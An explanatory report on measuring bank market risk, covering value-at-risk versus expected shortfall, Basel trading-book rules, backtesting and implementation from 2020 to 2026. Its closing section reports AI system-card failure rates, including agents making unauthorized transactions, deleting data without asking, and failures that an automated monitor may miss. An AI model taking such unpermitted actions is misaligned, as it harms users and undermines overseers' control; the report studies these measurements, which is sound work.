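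For each risk factor that fails, the bank estimates the loss over at least 20 days in a stress scenario at least as severe as the one used for ES. If it can't produce a scenario its supervisor accepts, it must assume the largest possible loss. Knowing less about a risk now tends to raise the bank's capital requirement, which reverses the old incentive.

The bank combines most of these losses, S₁, S₂ and so on, with a formula that gives limited credit for diversification:

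total = √((0.6 × ΣS)² + 0.64 × ΣS²)

Two losses of $10m combine to $16.5m. They would add up to $20m with no diversification, and to $14.1m if they were uncorrelated.

The stress scenarios cover only the risks a bank has identified. The Basel Committee's guidance on the current text allows a bank to leave some risk factors out of both expected shortfall and the stress scenarios if its supervisor doesn't object. A missing exposure of the kind that made UBS's figures wrong has to be found some other way.

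### A separate charge for defaults, still based on VaR

The incremental risk charge of 2009 produced very different results at different banks, partly because banks had so much freedom in designing their models. The Committee replaced it with a default risk charge that leaves them fewer choices. It moved the risk of downgrades into ES, whose longer horizons can accommodate it. The new charge also covers shares, and assumes that a company's share price drops to zero when the company defaults.

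The measure is a VaR at 99.9% confidence over one year. The Committee thus kept VaR for default losses, which suit it least because a bond typically pays in full until it defaults. Suppose a bank's only exposure is a bond with a 0.05% chance of defaulting within a year and losing $100m. Its 99.9% VaR is zero, and its 99.9% ES is $50m. The cut-off is much further into the tail than it was in 1996, so it is harder to hide a loss beyond it, but VaR still excludes a loss of any size if it is improbable enough. The problem shrinks in a portfolio of many bonds, where at least a few defaults are likely.

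No one can directly check a 99.9% one-year VaR, because a larger loss should occur only once in a thousand years. The Basel Committee accepts that standard backtesting is impossible and tells banks to rely on stress tests and other indirect checks. It says these should also cover events that have not happened before.

### Tests for each trading desk

A supervisor can now withdraw model approval from a single trading desk, which then moves to the standardised approach while the rest of the bank continues to use its models. To make withdrawal a realistic threat, the Committee rebuilt the standardised approach so that it responds to risk. Banks apply set shocks to their positions under high, medium and low correlations and use the largest result. All securitisations in the trading book must use the standardised approach.

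To keep using its model, a desk has to pass a backtest and a profit and loss attribution test. The attribution test compares the daily gains and losses that the risk model produces with those from the bank's own pricing system, assuming that the desk's positions stay unchanged. If the risk model omits something important, the two should drift apart. The Committee uses two statistics over 250 days:

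- The Spearman correlation measures how similarly the two systems rank the days from worst to best.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the risk model has a loss above $1m on 10 days and the pricing system has one on 35, the gap at that point is 25/250, or 0.10.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
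| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk uses its model |
| Amber | Any result between green and red | | The desk uses its model, and the bank pays a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk moves to the standardised approach |

The surcharge is the gap between the standardised requirement and the modeled one, multiplied by half the amber desks' share of the standardised requirement. If amber desks make up 40% of a $100m standardised requirement and the modeled requirement is $70m, the bank adds 20% of the $30m gap, or $6m.

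The attribution test is good at finding a model that omits a risk the desk faces every day, but much less good at finding one that fails in the tail. A risk model could match the pricing system perfectly on 247 days and show no gain or loss on the three worst, and the desk would still be well inside the green zone, with a KS statistic of 0.012 and a correlation of about 0.98. The backtest may not catch the problem either, because even an accurate 99% VaR should have two or three exceedances a year. The attribution test also depends on prices that move, and the prices of super senior tranches barely moved before the crisis.

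### How much capital the rules would add

The Basel Committee's estimate of the average increase in market risk capital, weighted by bank size, fell at each stage. An interim study in November 2015, with data from 44 banks, put the increase at 74% under the draft rules. Excluding one bank from the study halved the estimated increase in total capital requirements, from 4.7% to 2.3%. When it issued the finished standard, the Basel Committee (2016) estimated an average increase in market risk capital of 40% and a median of 22%. By 2019, the average had fallen to 22% and the median to 16%.

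The Basel Committee also used data from 37 banks at the end of 2017 to compare market risk's share of risk-weighted assets under each set of rules. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets and other exposures, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness. Banks multiply market risk capital by 12.5 to convert it to the same scale.

| Rules | Market risk as a share of risk-weighted assets |
| --- | --- |
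| Basel 2.5 | 4.4% |
| 2016 standard | 7.2% |
| 2019 standard | 5.3% |

If the banks' other risk-weighted assets stayed the same, a rise from 4.4% to 7.2% means the 2016 standard would have increased market risk capital by nearly 70%, far more than the 40% the Committee had announced. One reason is that the charge for risk factors with too little data was much higher than expected.

The Committee responded by loosening the data requirements and allowing some diversification among these factors. It also cut the standardised weights by 30% for interest rates and by 50% for currencies. Bloomberg's *Banks Win Break on Trading-Desk Capital as Basel Tones Down Rule* called the outcome a victory for big investment banks, which had campaigned for softer rules. Some of the changes corrected obvious mistakes, such as the treatment of seasonal commodities. But the Committee said it lowered the weights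 to keep total capital close to what it had originally expected, so it set the final level partly to meet a target and not only by measuring possible losses.

The 2019 estimate is also rough. For the risk factors with too little data, the Committee replaced each bank's own figure with the sample median, then reduced that median by 60% to allow for the new rules. It also assumed that no desk would fail its tests or stop using its model. Under the estimate, a quarter of the banks could expect their market risk requirement to fall by 19% or more, and another quarter could expect a rise of at least 58%.

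The Committee had planned for the new rules to start in January 2019, but in December 2017 its governing body postponed them to January 2022. Each country was then responsible for putting them into law.

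## The dispute over whether expected shortfall captures the tail

By definition, expected shortfall (ES) includes every loss beyond the cut-off, which is why the Basel Committee preferred it to value-at-risk (VaR). But a bank has to estimate ES from a few bad days, and its data may not include the losses that could ruin the bank. Statisticians also doubted that supervisors could check the estimates. The Basel rules use both measures, while the EU's insurance rules use VaR and the Swiss insurance rules use ES, according to Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures*.

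Even a perfectly estimated ES can hide the worst loss, because it is an average. Suppose one portfolio has a 1% chance of losing $20m, and another has a 0.99% chance of losing $5m and a 0.01% chance of losing $1,000m. The 99% ES is $20m for the first and about $15m for the second, so the portfolio that could lose $1,000m looks safer by this measure. In *Comparative analyses of expected shortfall and value-at-risk under market stress*, Yamai and Yoshiba give a similar example, in which a portfolio that can lose three-quarters of its value has a lower ES than one that never loses more than half. They conclude that both VaR and ES can underestimate the risk of large losses, but that the problem is less serious with ES.

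### Estimating an average from six days

The worst 2.5% of a 250-day record is about six days. Yamai and Yoshiba (2005), in *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall*, showed that ES needs a larger sample than VaR to be equally accurate. How much larger depends on the tail. Danielsson and Zhou (2016), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, worked out the error of each estimate in large samples. If k is the number of losses in the tail and a is the tail index (the exponent of a Pareto distribution), the variance of the relative error is approximately:

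VaR: 1 / (k × a²)

ES: 2(a − 1) / (k × a² × (a − 2))

At the same confidence level and a tail index of 3, the variance is four times as large for ES as for VaR, so a bank would need four times as much data to estimate ES as accurately. The Basel Committee's move from 99% VaR to 97.5% ES reduces this ratio to 1.6, because ES then averages two and a half times as many losses. At those confidence levels, the two measures are equally precise when the tail index is 6, but most financial assets have heavier tails than that.

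Danielsson and Zhou also simulated shorter records, drawing ten million samples of each length from a Student t distribution. The table shows the range that contained 99% of the estimates when the tail index was 3 and the true value was 100.

| Length of record | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 days | 65 to 216 | 60 to 214 |
| 2 years | 70 to 173 | 66 to 182 |
| 10 years | 84 to 123 | 82 to 131 |
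| 50 years | 92 to 109 | 91 to 112 |

With 300 days of data, an estimate of either measure can be less than two-thirds of the true value or more than double it. The choice of measure makes little difference by comparison, though VaR has a larger advantage when both use the same confidence level. In a summary of their research, Danielsson and Zhou give a range of 48 to 272 for ES with about a year of data, apparently at the 99% level. These ranges are optimistic because the simulations drew independent days from a distribution that never changed.

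Real share prices provide weaker evidence against ES. Danielsson and Zhou used daily returns on 7,686 US stocks from 1926 to 2014 and estimated the errors by repeatedly resampling blocks of 200 days from each record. ES had the larger relative error in only 29% of the 600-day records and 45% of the 5,000-day records. However, resampling can only reuse losses already in a record, so if the record contains no extreme loss, the method probably makes ES look more precise than it is.

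In short records, 97.5% ES and 99% VaR also give similar figures. At a tail index of 3, ES should be 11% higher than VaR, but in the simulated 300-day records it was only 3% higher on average, mostly because historical simulation overestimated VaR by 9%. In the 600-day records of real stocks, ES was higher than VaR only 57% of the time. Danielsson and Zhou suggested that a regulator could get nearly the same result by multiplying VaR by a small constant.

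That would work if every portfolio had a similar tail, but Books A and B have the same VaR and need very different multiples of it. MSCI (2012), which had bought the company behind RiskMetrics, made this argument in its response to the Basel Committee's first consultation. It wrote that a larger multiplier would be a simpler way to raise capital requirements, but that ES can respond to changes in the tail that don't affect VaR. Danielsson and Zhou accept that a regulator might prefer ES even if it is less accurate, because banks can manipulate it less easily than VaR.

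The overlapping ten-day periods in the Basel rules increase estimation error. Danielsson and Zhou tested this with two years of simulated data, a tail index of 3 and a true ten-day VaR of 100. Overlapping periods gave estimates from 56 to 365, while multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of ten gave 75 to 184. The results for ES were similar. When volatility varied from day to day, as it does in real markets, the difference was much smaller, with estimates from 57 to 228 for overlapping periods and 72 to 200 for scaled one-day VaR.

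### How far one loss can move the estimate

In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) started with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives at the French bank Société Générale. The 99% VaR was $8.9m and the 99% ES was $9.3m. They then added one more loss and recalculated both. The table applies their method to three possible losses.

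| Added loss | New 99% ES | Increase in ES | Increase in 99% VaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20m | $10.4m | 12% | At most 5% |
| $100m | $18.4m | 98% | At most 5% |
| $1,000m | $108m | More than 1,000% | At most 5% |

The extra loss moves VaR up to the next-largest loss in the record, however large the extra loss is, while ES rises in proportion to it, without limit.

Statisticians call an estimate robust if a small change in the underlying distribution changes the estimate only slightly. Cont and colleagues studied a broad class of risk measures, all weighted averages of VaR at different confidence levels. They proved that no measure in this class can be both robust and subadditive when a bank uses historical simulation. A regulator who insists that diversification should never increase measured risk must therefore accept an estimate that one extreme observation can change greatly.

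Robustness is useful if the extreme observation is a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point. But if the $1,000m loss is real, an estimate that barely responds to it has the fault ES was meant to correct. Cont and colleagues proposed a compromise that averages VaR over a range of confidence levels ending just below 100%. This measure is robust but leaves out the worst losses, so a bank could still hide a large enough loss there. They also noted that if the excluded share is smaller than one observation, the compromise is indistinguishable from ES. The theoretical distinction between robust and non-robust measures may therefore matter little in a 250-day record.

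VaR isn't always the more robust choice either. If a bank estimates VaR by fitting a normal distribution to its data, an extra loss changes the estimate in proportion to the square of the loss. A very large loss can then change VaR more than it would change ES estimated by historical simulation.

The comparison can also reverse when a bank chooses its portfolio to make the risk figure low. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* found that in many simple problems of this kind, minimizing VaR generally gives non-robust results and minimizing ES gives robust ones. A portfolio designed to have a low VaR tends to have its losses just beyond the cut-off, where a small error in the probabilities matters most. For example, the trader who rearranged Book A's insurance left a 0.8% chance of losing $25m, with a 99% VaR of zero and an ES of $20m. If the true chance is 1.1%, VaR jumps to $25m,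 while ES rises only from $20m to $25m.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose tomorrow's loss is equally likely to be $0, $1m or $8m, and a forecaster is penalised for errors. The best forecast is the mean, $3m, if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median, $1m, if the penalty is the size of the error. 99% VaR is the best forecast if the penalty is $99 for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and $1 for each dollar by which the loss falls below the forecast.

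A quantity is *elicitable* if, under some penalty rule, forecasting its true value gives the lowest expected penalty. A supervisor can then compare two models by adding up their penalties over the same days. In 2011, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that VaR is elicitable under mild conditions but ES is not.

Book A has a 2% chance of losing $10m, and Book C has a 0.5% chance of losing $20m. Both have a 99% ES of $10m. If a penalty rule worked for ES, it would make $10m the best forecast for either book.

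Suppose a coin toss decides which book the bank will own tomorrow, and the forecaster must give a forecast before the toss. The expected penalty is the average of the two books' expected penalties. A forecast of $10m minimizes both, so it also minimizes their average. But the bank now has a 0.25% chance of losing $20m and a 1% chance of losing $10m, which gives an ES of $12.5m. The wrong forecast therefore gets the lowest expected penalty under this rule, and the same argument applies to any other rule.

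Some people took this to mean that supervisors could not backtest ES properly. In *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation*, Wang cites Gneiting's paper for the argument that VaR is straightforward to backtest and ES is difficult. But in 2016, Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved that the two measures are elicitable together, so a penalty rule can work if the forecaster reports both. In the coin-toss example, Book A has a VaR of $10m and Book C has a VaR of zero, so the same pair of VaR and ES figures can no longer be correct for both.

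Knowing VaR helps because it turns ES into an ordinary average:

ES = VaR + (average excess over VaR) / (1 − α)

The average covers all days and counts the excess as zero when the loss is below VaR. For Book C, the average excess is 0.5% of $20m, or $0.1m. Dividing by 1% gives an ES of $10m.

### Backtesting expected shortfall

Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely argued in 2014 that elicitability matters for ranking models, but that a supervisor can test a single model without it. They proposed several backtests for ES. One of them adds up the losses on days when the loss exceeded VaR, after dividing each loss by that day's ES forecast:

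Z = 1 − (sum of loss/ES on exceedance days) / (T × (1 − α))

T is the number of days. If the model is accurate, Z should average zero, and a negative value suggests the bank has underestimated its risk. With 250 days and 97.5% ES, an accurate model has about a 5% chance of producing a Z below roughly −0.7, whether its tail is thin or fairly heavy.

Suppose a bank forecasts an ES of $10m every day and has eight exceedances with an average loss of $15m. Eight is not unusual when 6.25 are expected, so a backtest that only counts exceedances would not reject the model. But the losses total $120m, when the expected total is about $62.5m. This gives a Z of −0.92, which is strong enough evidence to question the model.

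The test still depends on a few days. In this example, one more loss of $50m would lower Z by 0.8, so an accurate model could fail because of a single unlucky day.

A newer test, proposed in *E-backtesting* (2022) by Qiuqi Wang, Ruodu Wang and Johanna Ziegel, works as a series of bets against the bank's forecasts and doesn't require the supervisor to assume a shape for the tail. The supervisor starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes a small part of it each day. The supervisor loses a little on most days but gains a lot when the bank's trading loss is well above VaR. If the bank's VaR is accurate and its ES is not too low, the supervisor can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The supervisor can check the total every day and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without waiting for a full year.

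Supervisors can backtest ES, but the Basel Committee still uses VaR for backtesting. Risk.net's *In-depth introduction* reported that some found it odd to combine the two measures. VaR is more practical because the supervisor only has to check whether each day's loss exceeded it, so one enormous loss can't decide the result. The final rules count each desk's exceedances at both 97.5% and 99%, which gives a rough check on the shape of the tail but not on the size of the losses.

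Counting exceedances also leaves room for error. Danielsson and Zhou (2017) calculate that a bank with 1,000 days of data could report a VaR that losses exceed 1.62% of the time, which would still be statistically consistent with the intended 1%.

MSCI thought calibrating the measure to a crisis was a greater obstacle to backtesting than the move to ES. A backtest checks a forecast for tomorrow, but the ES in the capital formula estimates the bank's losses if the worst year on record returned. In a calm year, losses should fall far short of that estimate, so they are little help in judging whether it is right. Rewarding accurate daily forecasts would also favor models that react quickly to volatility, and those models raise capital requirements just as a crisis begins. MSCI recommended that supervisors first check whether a model covers every important source of risk, since leaving one out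 is a more serious error than misjudging its volatility.

### When the average is infinite

For a Pareto distribution with exponent a greater than 1, ES is a/(a − 1) times VaR. The ratio is 1.5 when a is 3 and grows without limit as a approaches 1. ES is infinite when a is 1 or less. More generally, *Extreme Conditional Tail Moment Estimation under Dependence* defines ES only for losses with a finite mean.

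A bank that estimates ES from data would not discover that the true ES is infinite, because the average of a finite number of losses is always finite. Suppose a = 1 and the smallest loss is $0.1m, which gives a 99% VaR of $10m. The table shows the approximate median result from historical simulation.

| Length of record | Typical estimate of 97.5% ES |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year (250 days) | $13m |
| 10 years | $23m |
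| 100 years | $33m |
| 1,000 years | $42m |
| True value | Infinite |

After one year, the bank would typically report an ES of about $13m, which looks reasonable next to a VaR of $10m. Yet it would have a 22% chance of losing more than $100m on at least one day in the following year. The only sign of trouble is that the ES estimate tends to keep rising as the bank collects more data, and a bank with a few years of data could easily mistake the rise for an ordinary change in the market.

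Stock returns don't appear to have tails this heavy. Danielsson and Zhou estimated an average tail index of 3.31 for US stocks, ranging from 1.71 to 5.78. Their formula for the error in estimated ES requires a tail index above 2, so at the lower end of this range ES is finite but the variance of its estimate is not. Operational losses, such as those from fraud, can have heavier tails. Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy estimated in 2004 that the tail index of these losses was below 1 in six of eight banking business lines.

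No bank can lose an infinite amount, so the losses in the example could be capped. With a cap of $10bn, the 97.5% ES is about $35m, which is usable but still nearly three times the typical estimate from one year of data. It also depends on the cap, which the bank has to choose. VaR avoids the problem only because it leaves out the size of the losses that cause it.

### Losses that are not in the data

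The risk consultant David Rowe argued in 2012 that ES can give false assurance about losses missing from the data. A bank may think it has measured the whole tail when it has only averaged the worst events in its record. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. For example, a healthy company's bond prices don't show the sudden fall that would follow its default.

MSCI made a similar point about the profit and loss attribution test. If a bank's risk model and its pricing system both treat a mortgage-backed tranche like an ordinary AAA corporate bond, their results will match and the test won't reveal the missing risk. MSCI also warned that calibrating ES to a single crisis could encourage banks to hedge against a repeat of it while remaining exposed to a different one. It suggested simulating losses from many past periods and giving extra weight to the stressful ones, which would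 cover more kinds of crisis, but still only those that have already happened.

ES makes it easier to include an event that has never happened. Suppose a bank's losses follow a normal distribution with a 99% VaR of $10m and an ES of $11.5m. Its risk managers then add an imagined event with a 0.1% chance of costing $500m. VaR rises only to $10.2m, but ES rises to about $60m. The weakness is that the probability is a guess. ES would be about $36m if the managers chose 0.05%, and about $109m if they chose 0.2%.

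A stress test avoids this guess. Managers can see that the event would cost $500m and decide whether the bank could survive it, without agreeing on how likely it is. Taleb proposed this alternative to VaR in 1997. Stress tests also suit risks with almost no history, such as those of a new type of security.

But a stress test helps only if someone imagines the event and takes it seriously. UBS ran stress tests before the crisis, and its scenarios were too mild. In a *reverse stress test*, managers start with the bank's failure and ask what could have caused it, so they can't begin with a comfortable scenario. They still have to think of the causes, and they may dismiss the most dangerous one as implausible. If a regulator sets the scenario for every bank, managers have less freedom to choose a mild one, but the banks may all prepare for the same crisis and miss another.

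## Putting the new rule into force, 2020 to 2026

### March 2020 under the old rules

When markets crashed in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, banks still calculated their capital from VaR and stressed VaR under the 2009 rules. Their recent data again came mostly from calm markets, and many large banks had more exceedances in a few weeks than they should have had in a year.

If volatility triples before a bank updates its data, normally distributed losses exceed its 99% VaR on about 22% of days. That is about five exceedances in a month, enough to leave the backtest's green zone. Markets moved more violently than this in March 2020, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 10% on one day and 13% on another.

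The 2009 formula also counted the same crisis twice, because ordinary VaR rises in a crisis and stressed VaR already assumes one. For $100m of shares whose daily volatility triples from 0.7% to 2.1%, required capital would eventually rise from $62m to $93m, and to $124m if the bank also reached the red zone. The rules that introduced ES are usually called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). *FRTB comes too late for Covid crisis*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, pointed out that ES would have ended the duplication, although backtesting would still have been a problem. Under the new formula, required capital for the shares would be about $23m both before and during the crisis, or $31m with the highest multiplier, plus a charge for defaults.

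Supervisors relaxed the old rules instead. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) let banks offset a higher multiplier by reducing a separate requirement for risks missing from VaR. In June 2020 the EU changed its law so that supervisors could ignore exceedances that were not caused by a fault in the bank's model. These changes kept capital requirements from jumping during the market turmoil, but they also suspended the penalty for models that reacted slowly, at a time when those models were failing again.

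In March 2020 the Basel Committee's oversight body delayed the new rule's start date by a year, to January 2023, because of the pandemic.

### Where expected shortfall applies

Most countries missed the new date. According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025), the revised market risk rules were in effect in nearly 40% of 27 jurisdictions at the end of September 2025, compared with around 80% for the revised credit risk rules. In the United States, the EU and the UK, banks that use their own models still calculate capital from VaR.

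| Jurisdiction | Status in December 2026 | Measure in banks' capital models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, Japan | In force | ES |
| Switzerland | In force since January 2025 | ES |
| EU | Due in January 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 | VaR and stressed VaR |
| UK | Standardised approach due in January 2027, internal models in January 2028 | VaR and stressed VaR |
| United States | Proposed in March 2026 | VaR and stressed VaR |

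Even where the rules are in force, a bank can avoid ES by choosing the standardised approach. Wood (2026) reported in September, in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, that Bank of Montreal and UBS had both done so. UBS, whose VaR had left out $50bn of mortgage tranches before the 2008 crisis, has therefore gone from using VaR to using no market risk model in its capital calculation.

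UBS's market risk-weighted assets were $23.8bn at the end of 2025, equivalent to about $1.9bn of capital. *UBS's market RWAs fall below pre-FRTB levels* compares this with $22.5bn in mid-2024, when the bank still used a mix of models and standardised formulas. UBS was also running down unwanted assets, so the similar totals don't show that the old and new methods are equally strict.

### The US proposal

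The Federal Reserve and two other US agencies proposed their version of the Basel rules in 2023. They published a new proposal in March 2026 after what the law firm Debevoise (2026) called "significant backlash". Another law firm, Simpson Thacher (2026), reports that the new proposal raises the threshold for the main framework from $100bn to $700bn. The market risk rules have a separate test based on trading and would apply to any bank that trades enough.

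Under the US proposal, banks use the standardised approach unless their supervisor approves a model for a given trading desk. The Basel standards have an output floor, which stops modelled capital requirements from falling too far below standardised ones. The US proposal has no floor for market risk, so using models could reduce banks' capital requirements further.

Those savings could be large. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates, from data supplied by the eight largest US banks, that their market risk capital would rise by about 89% if every desk used the standardised approach, but by about 30% if the banks used models wherever they currently have approval. On these figures, using models would cut the new requirement by nearly a third. ISDA is the derivatives industry's trade body, and its members include banks that want lower requirements. Market risk experts quoted by Wilkes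 (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*, thought the US rules gave banks more reason to use models than the UK rules did.

The US Basel III proposal set no start date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported that without one, risk teams would struggle to get the resources to prepare. Comments closed in June 2026, and the agencies had not issued a final rule by the end of September.

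### Delay and relief in the UK and the EU

The UK first planned to apply the new rules from January 2025 but postponed the date repeatedly, partly to see what the United States would do. Most of the rules now start in January 2027, but the part on internal models will not apply until January 2028. Draft regulations summarized by the law firm A&O Shearman would let banks keep their existing models until then.

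The PRA's *CP9/26* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, proposed to make the new models easier to use. One change addresses cases where approving models desk by desk raises a bank's total requirement even though the model lowers the desk's own. Suppose a bank's standardised requirement is $100m for all its desks together but, calculated separately, $40m for one desk and $80m for the rest, because the desks partly hedge each other. If a model lowers the first desk's requirement to $30m, the bank has to add that to the $80m, and its total rises to $110m. The PRA would instead subtract the desk's $40m from the original $100m and add the modelled $30m, for a total of $90m.

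This change corrects a flaw, but others weaken safeguards, at least for a time. The profit and loss attribution test, which compares a desk's risk model with the bank's pricing system, would have no automatic consequences for three years instead of one. A bank would also need only 16 observed prices a year, down from 24, to model a risk factor with a horizon longer than 20 days. The PRA argued that the longer horizon already raises capital for illiquidity, so requiring 24 could count illiquidity twice.

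The EU has gone further. On 4 June, the European Commission adopted its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), which provides relief from January 2027 until the end of 2029. According to MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, extendable by another three.

Under this act, a desk can keep using its model even if it fails the attribution test, and banks may calculate ES weekly instead of daily. The model for default losses multiplies the default probability of highly rated governments by zero, so a rare but potentially enormous loss has no effect on the result. The Commission justifies this as consistent with the standardised approach, which already requires no default capital for these governments.

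A bank may include a risk factor in its ES model with as few as two observed prices, but the horizon gets longer as the number of prices falls. The bank divides 250 by the number of prices and rounds up to the next standard horizon. Five prices give 50 days, which rounds up to 60, and the longer horizon multiplies the ten-day loss by about 2.4. This is a reasonable penalty for infrequent trading, but it can only enlarge the price movements already in the model, and five prices a year may not include the sudden drop that matters most.

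The largest concession is an optional multiplier for banks whose requirements would otherwise rise. If the new rules require $130m and the old ones $100m, the bank multiplies the new figure by 0.77 to get $100m. It recalibrates the multiplier every three months, so it has to keep calculating the old requirement. VaR, which the new rules were meant to replace, could therefore still determine how much capital banks with approved VaR models must hold until the end of 2029.

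The Commission's main justification is that EU banks compete with banks in countries that have delayed or softened the rules. It also plans permanent changes. In May, Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that work on them would begin later in the year, to keep competition with the United States fair. On 3 December, Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission would probably drop its discount for the standardised approach. Dealers wanted a new correlation setting to recognize diversification across asset classes.

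The Basel Committee (2026) announced in March that its oversight body still expected "full and consistent implementation" by all members. The Committee can't enforce this, and each delay or concession by one authority gives others a reason to do the same.

### Why few banks use the new models

The Basel Committee had intended models to remain an important part of the system. As the rules began to take effect, *Why FRTB models are on the edge of extinction* reported that only four banks were known to be applying to use models. In 2026 the PRA found that "a surprisingly small number of firms" planned to adopt them in the UK, and the European Commission described worldwide adoption as very limited.

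Banks had been moving this way for some time. An earlier Risk.net article, *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB*, reported that one globally important bank planned to give up models altogether. Two others expected very few banks to keep them for more than half of their trading desks.

A bank that uses models has to collect price data for its risk factors, pass tests on each trading desk and still calculate the standardised requirement. The capital saving can be small, because risk factors with too few prices attract a large extra charge. The PRA found that this charge made up a material part of modelled capital and covered far more risk factors than the regulator had expected.

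Low adoption also makes the data problem worse. Outside companies could pool and sell price observations from many banks, which would help each bank prove that a risk factor trades often enough. But the Commission notes that these services have been slow to develop because so few banks use models. With less data, banks face the extra charge on more of their risk factors, which makes models even less attractive.

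### What the standardised approach measures instead

A bank on the standardised approach doesn't calculate ES for its market risk capital. It applies the regulator's shocks to its positions and adds charges for defaults and unusual products. ES still has some indirect influence. The Basel Committee said in 2013 that it intended to use an ES method to set the standardised weights, although it later cut several of them.

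Fixed shocks remove some of the problems of 2007. A bank can't lower its requirement by using calm data, and it gains nothing by moving losses just past a 99% cut-off. But it can still move losses into market falls larger than the shock. Suppose the shock is a 25% fall in share prices, and a bank has sold insurance that pays out only if prices fall by more than 40%. The shock produces a modest loss for the bank, because the insurance it sold becomes more valuable, but a 50% fall could ruin it.

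The residual risk add-on, part of the standardised approach, bases the capital charge for certain unusual products on their face value, not on a probability or a shock. It is crude, and the Commission objects that it can ignore effective hedges, but face value would have drawn attention to UBS's tranches. The EU act exempts three types of derivative from the charge until the end of 2029.

Even a bank that uses models calculates only part of its market risk capital with ES. ISDA estimates that default charges make up about 51% of market risk capital under the US proposal, and US banks would not be allowed to model them. Under the Basel rules, banks must also use the standardised approach for all securitisations in the trading book. ES could therefore determine less than half of the requirement at the banks that use it most.

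### The dispute over easing the rules

ISDA argues that the proposed US requirements are still too high for the risks involved and would raise companies' borrowing and hedging costs. It points out that the eight largest US banks increased their highest-quality capital from about $214bn before the 2008 crisis to $1,025bn in 2025. These banks came through the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though ISDA believes the main problem in those periods was a shortage of market liquidity, not a threat to the banks themselves. Their survival is some evidence of resilience, but central banks intervened on a huge scale in March 2020, so it is hard to know how the banks would have fared without that help.

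ISDA's detailed complaints are more persuasive than its general one. For example, it says the default charge doesn't properly recognize short-dated derivatives that hedge longer-dated shares. But its recommendations go well beyond correcting such cases. Together they would reduce the increase under the standardised approach from 89% to 44%, and the increase with models from 30% to zero.

In an ISDA survey republished by Mondo Visione, 15 of 31 banks wanted the EU to delay the rule again, while 16 wanted it to start in January 2027. Delay adds to banks' costs because they have to maintain the old system while they prepare the new one.

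Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the US agencies to withdraw their proposal. It calls the cuts in market risk requirements "reckless and unjustified" and objects that banks would rely more on internal models, whose failures prompted the reform. It also criticizes the agencies for using data collected in 2023 for a different proposal, and says their departures from the Basel standards consistently lower capital.

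ISDA's forecast of higher requirements is compatible with Better Markets' complaint about cuts because ISDA compares the proposal with the rules now in force, while Better Markets objects to departures from the stricter international Basel standards. On ISDA's figures, US banks would need more market risk capital than they do today, even if they would need less than under the Basel standards.

Better Markets' objection to models is harder to reconcile with the original aim of the reform. ES can determine capital only on desks that use models, so regulators who want to apply it more widely have to make models more attractive. They are doing this partly by suspending or loosening the tests meant to catch bad models. Even so, the risk managers interviewed in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) expected model use to increase only slightly, on a limited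 number of desks.

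## Average and tail measures of harm from AI models, 2023 to 2026

Banks measure losses in money, but AI developers have no common unit for the harm their models might do, so they usually count failures. A person or another AI model judges a model's responses to a set of test prompts (questions or tasks), and the developer reports the share that were unsafe. This failure rate is an average-case metric, which gives the typical level of harm but not the size of the worst cases.

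### Three failure rates from 2026

Developers publish failure rates in system cards, the safety documents they release with new models. Two of the rates below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the third from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, both published in September. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

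| Model and setting | Failure rate | What the rate leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, difficult workplace tasks | 3.0% | The size of the damage, and how often such tasks arise in normal use |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding tasks | 0.063% | Failures too rare to appear in 54,218 tasks |
| Mythos 5.1, use inside Anthropic | Below 0.01% | Severity, and failures that monitoring missed |

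In the workplace tests, Astra used email, sales software and similar applications under ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI measured the rate of outcomes the user had not wanted, which was 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol when both models had instructions on when to ask for approval. OpenAI also gives rates by type of failure, such as 4.3% for unauthorized transactions, but a $5 purchase and a $5m purchase would count equally. The tests were deliberately adversarial, so 3.0% is not an estimate of how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

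For the coding figure, OpenAI took tasks its own staff had given to AI models and had Astra redo the last step with simulated tools. An automated monitor graded each result from 0 to 4 and flagged 34 of the 54,218 tasks at level 3 or higher. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The grade depends on the kind of behavior, not the resulting loss, so deleting a test file could get the same grade as deleting a company's only copy of its records. OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside users.

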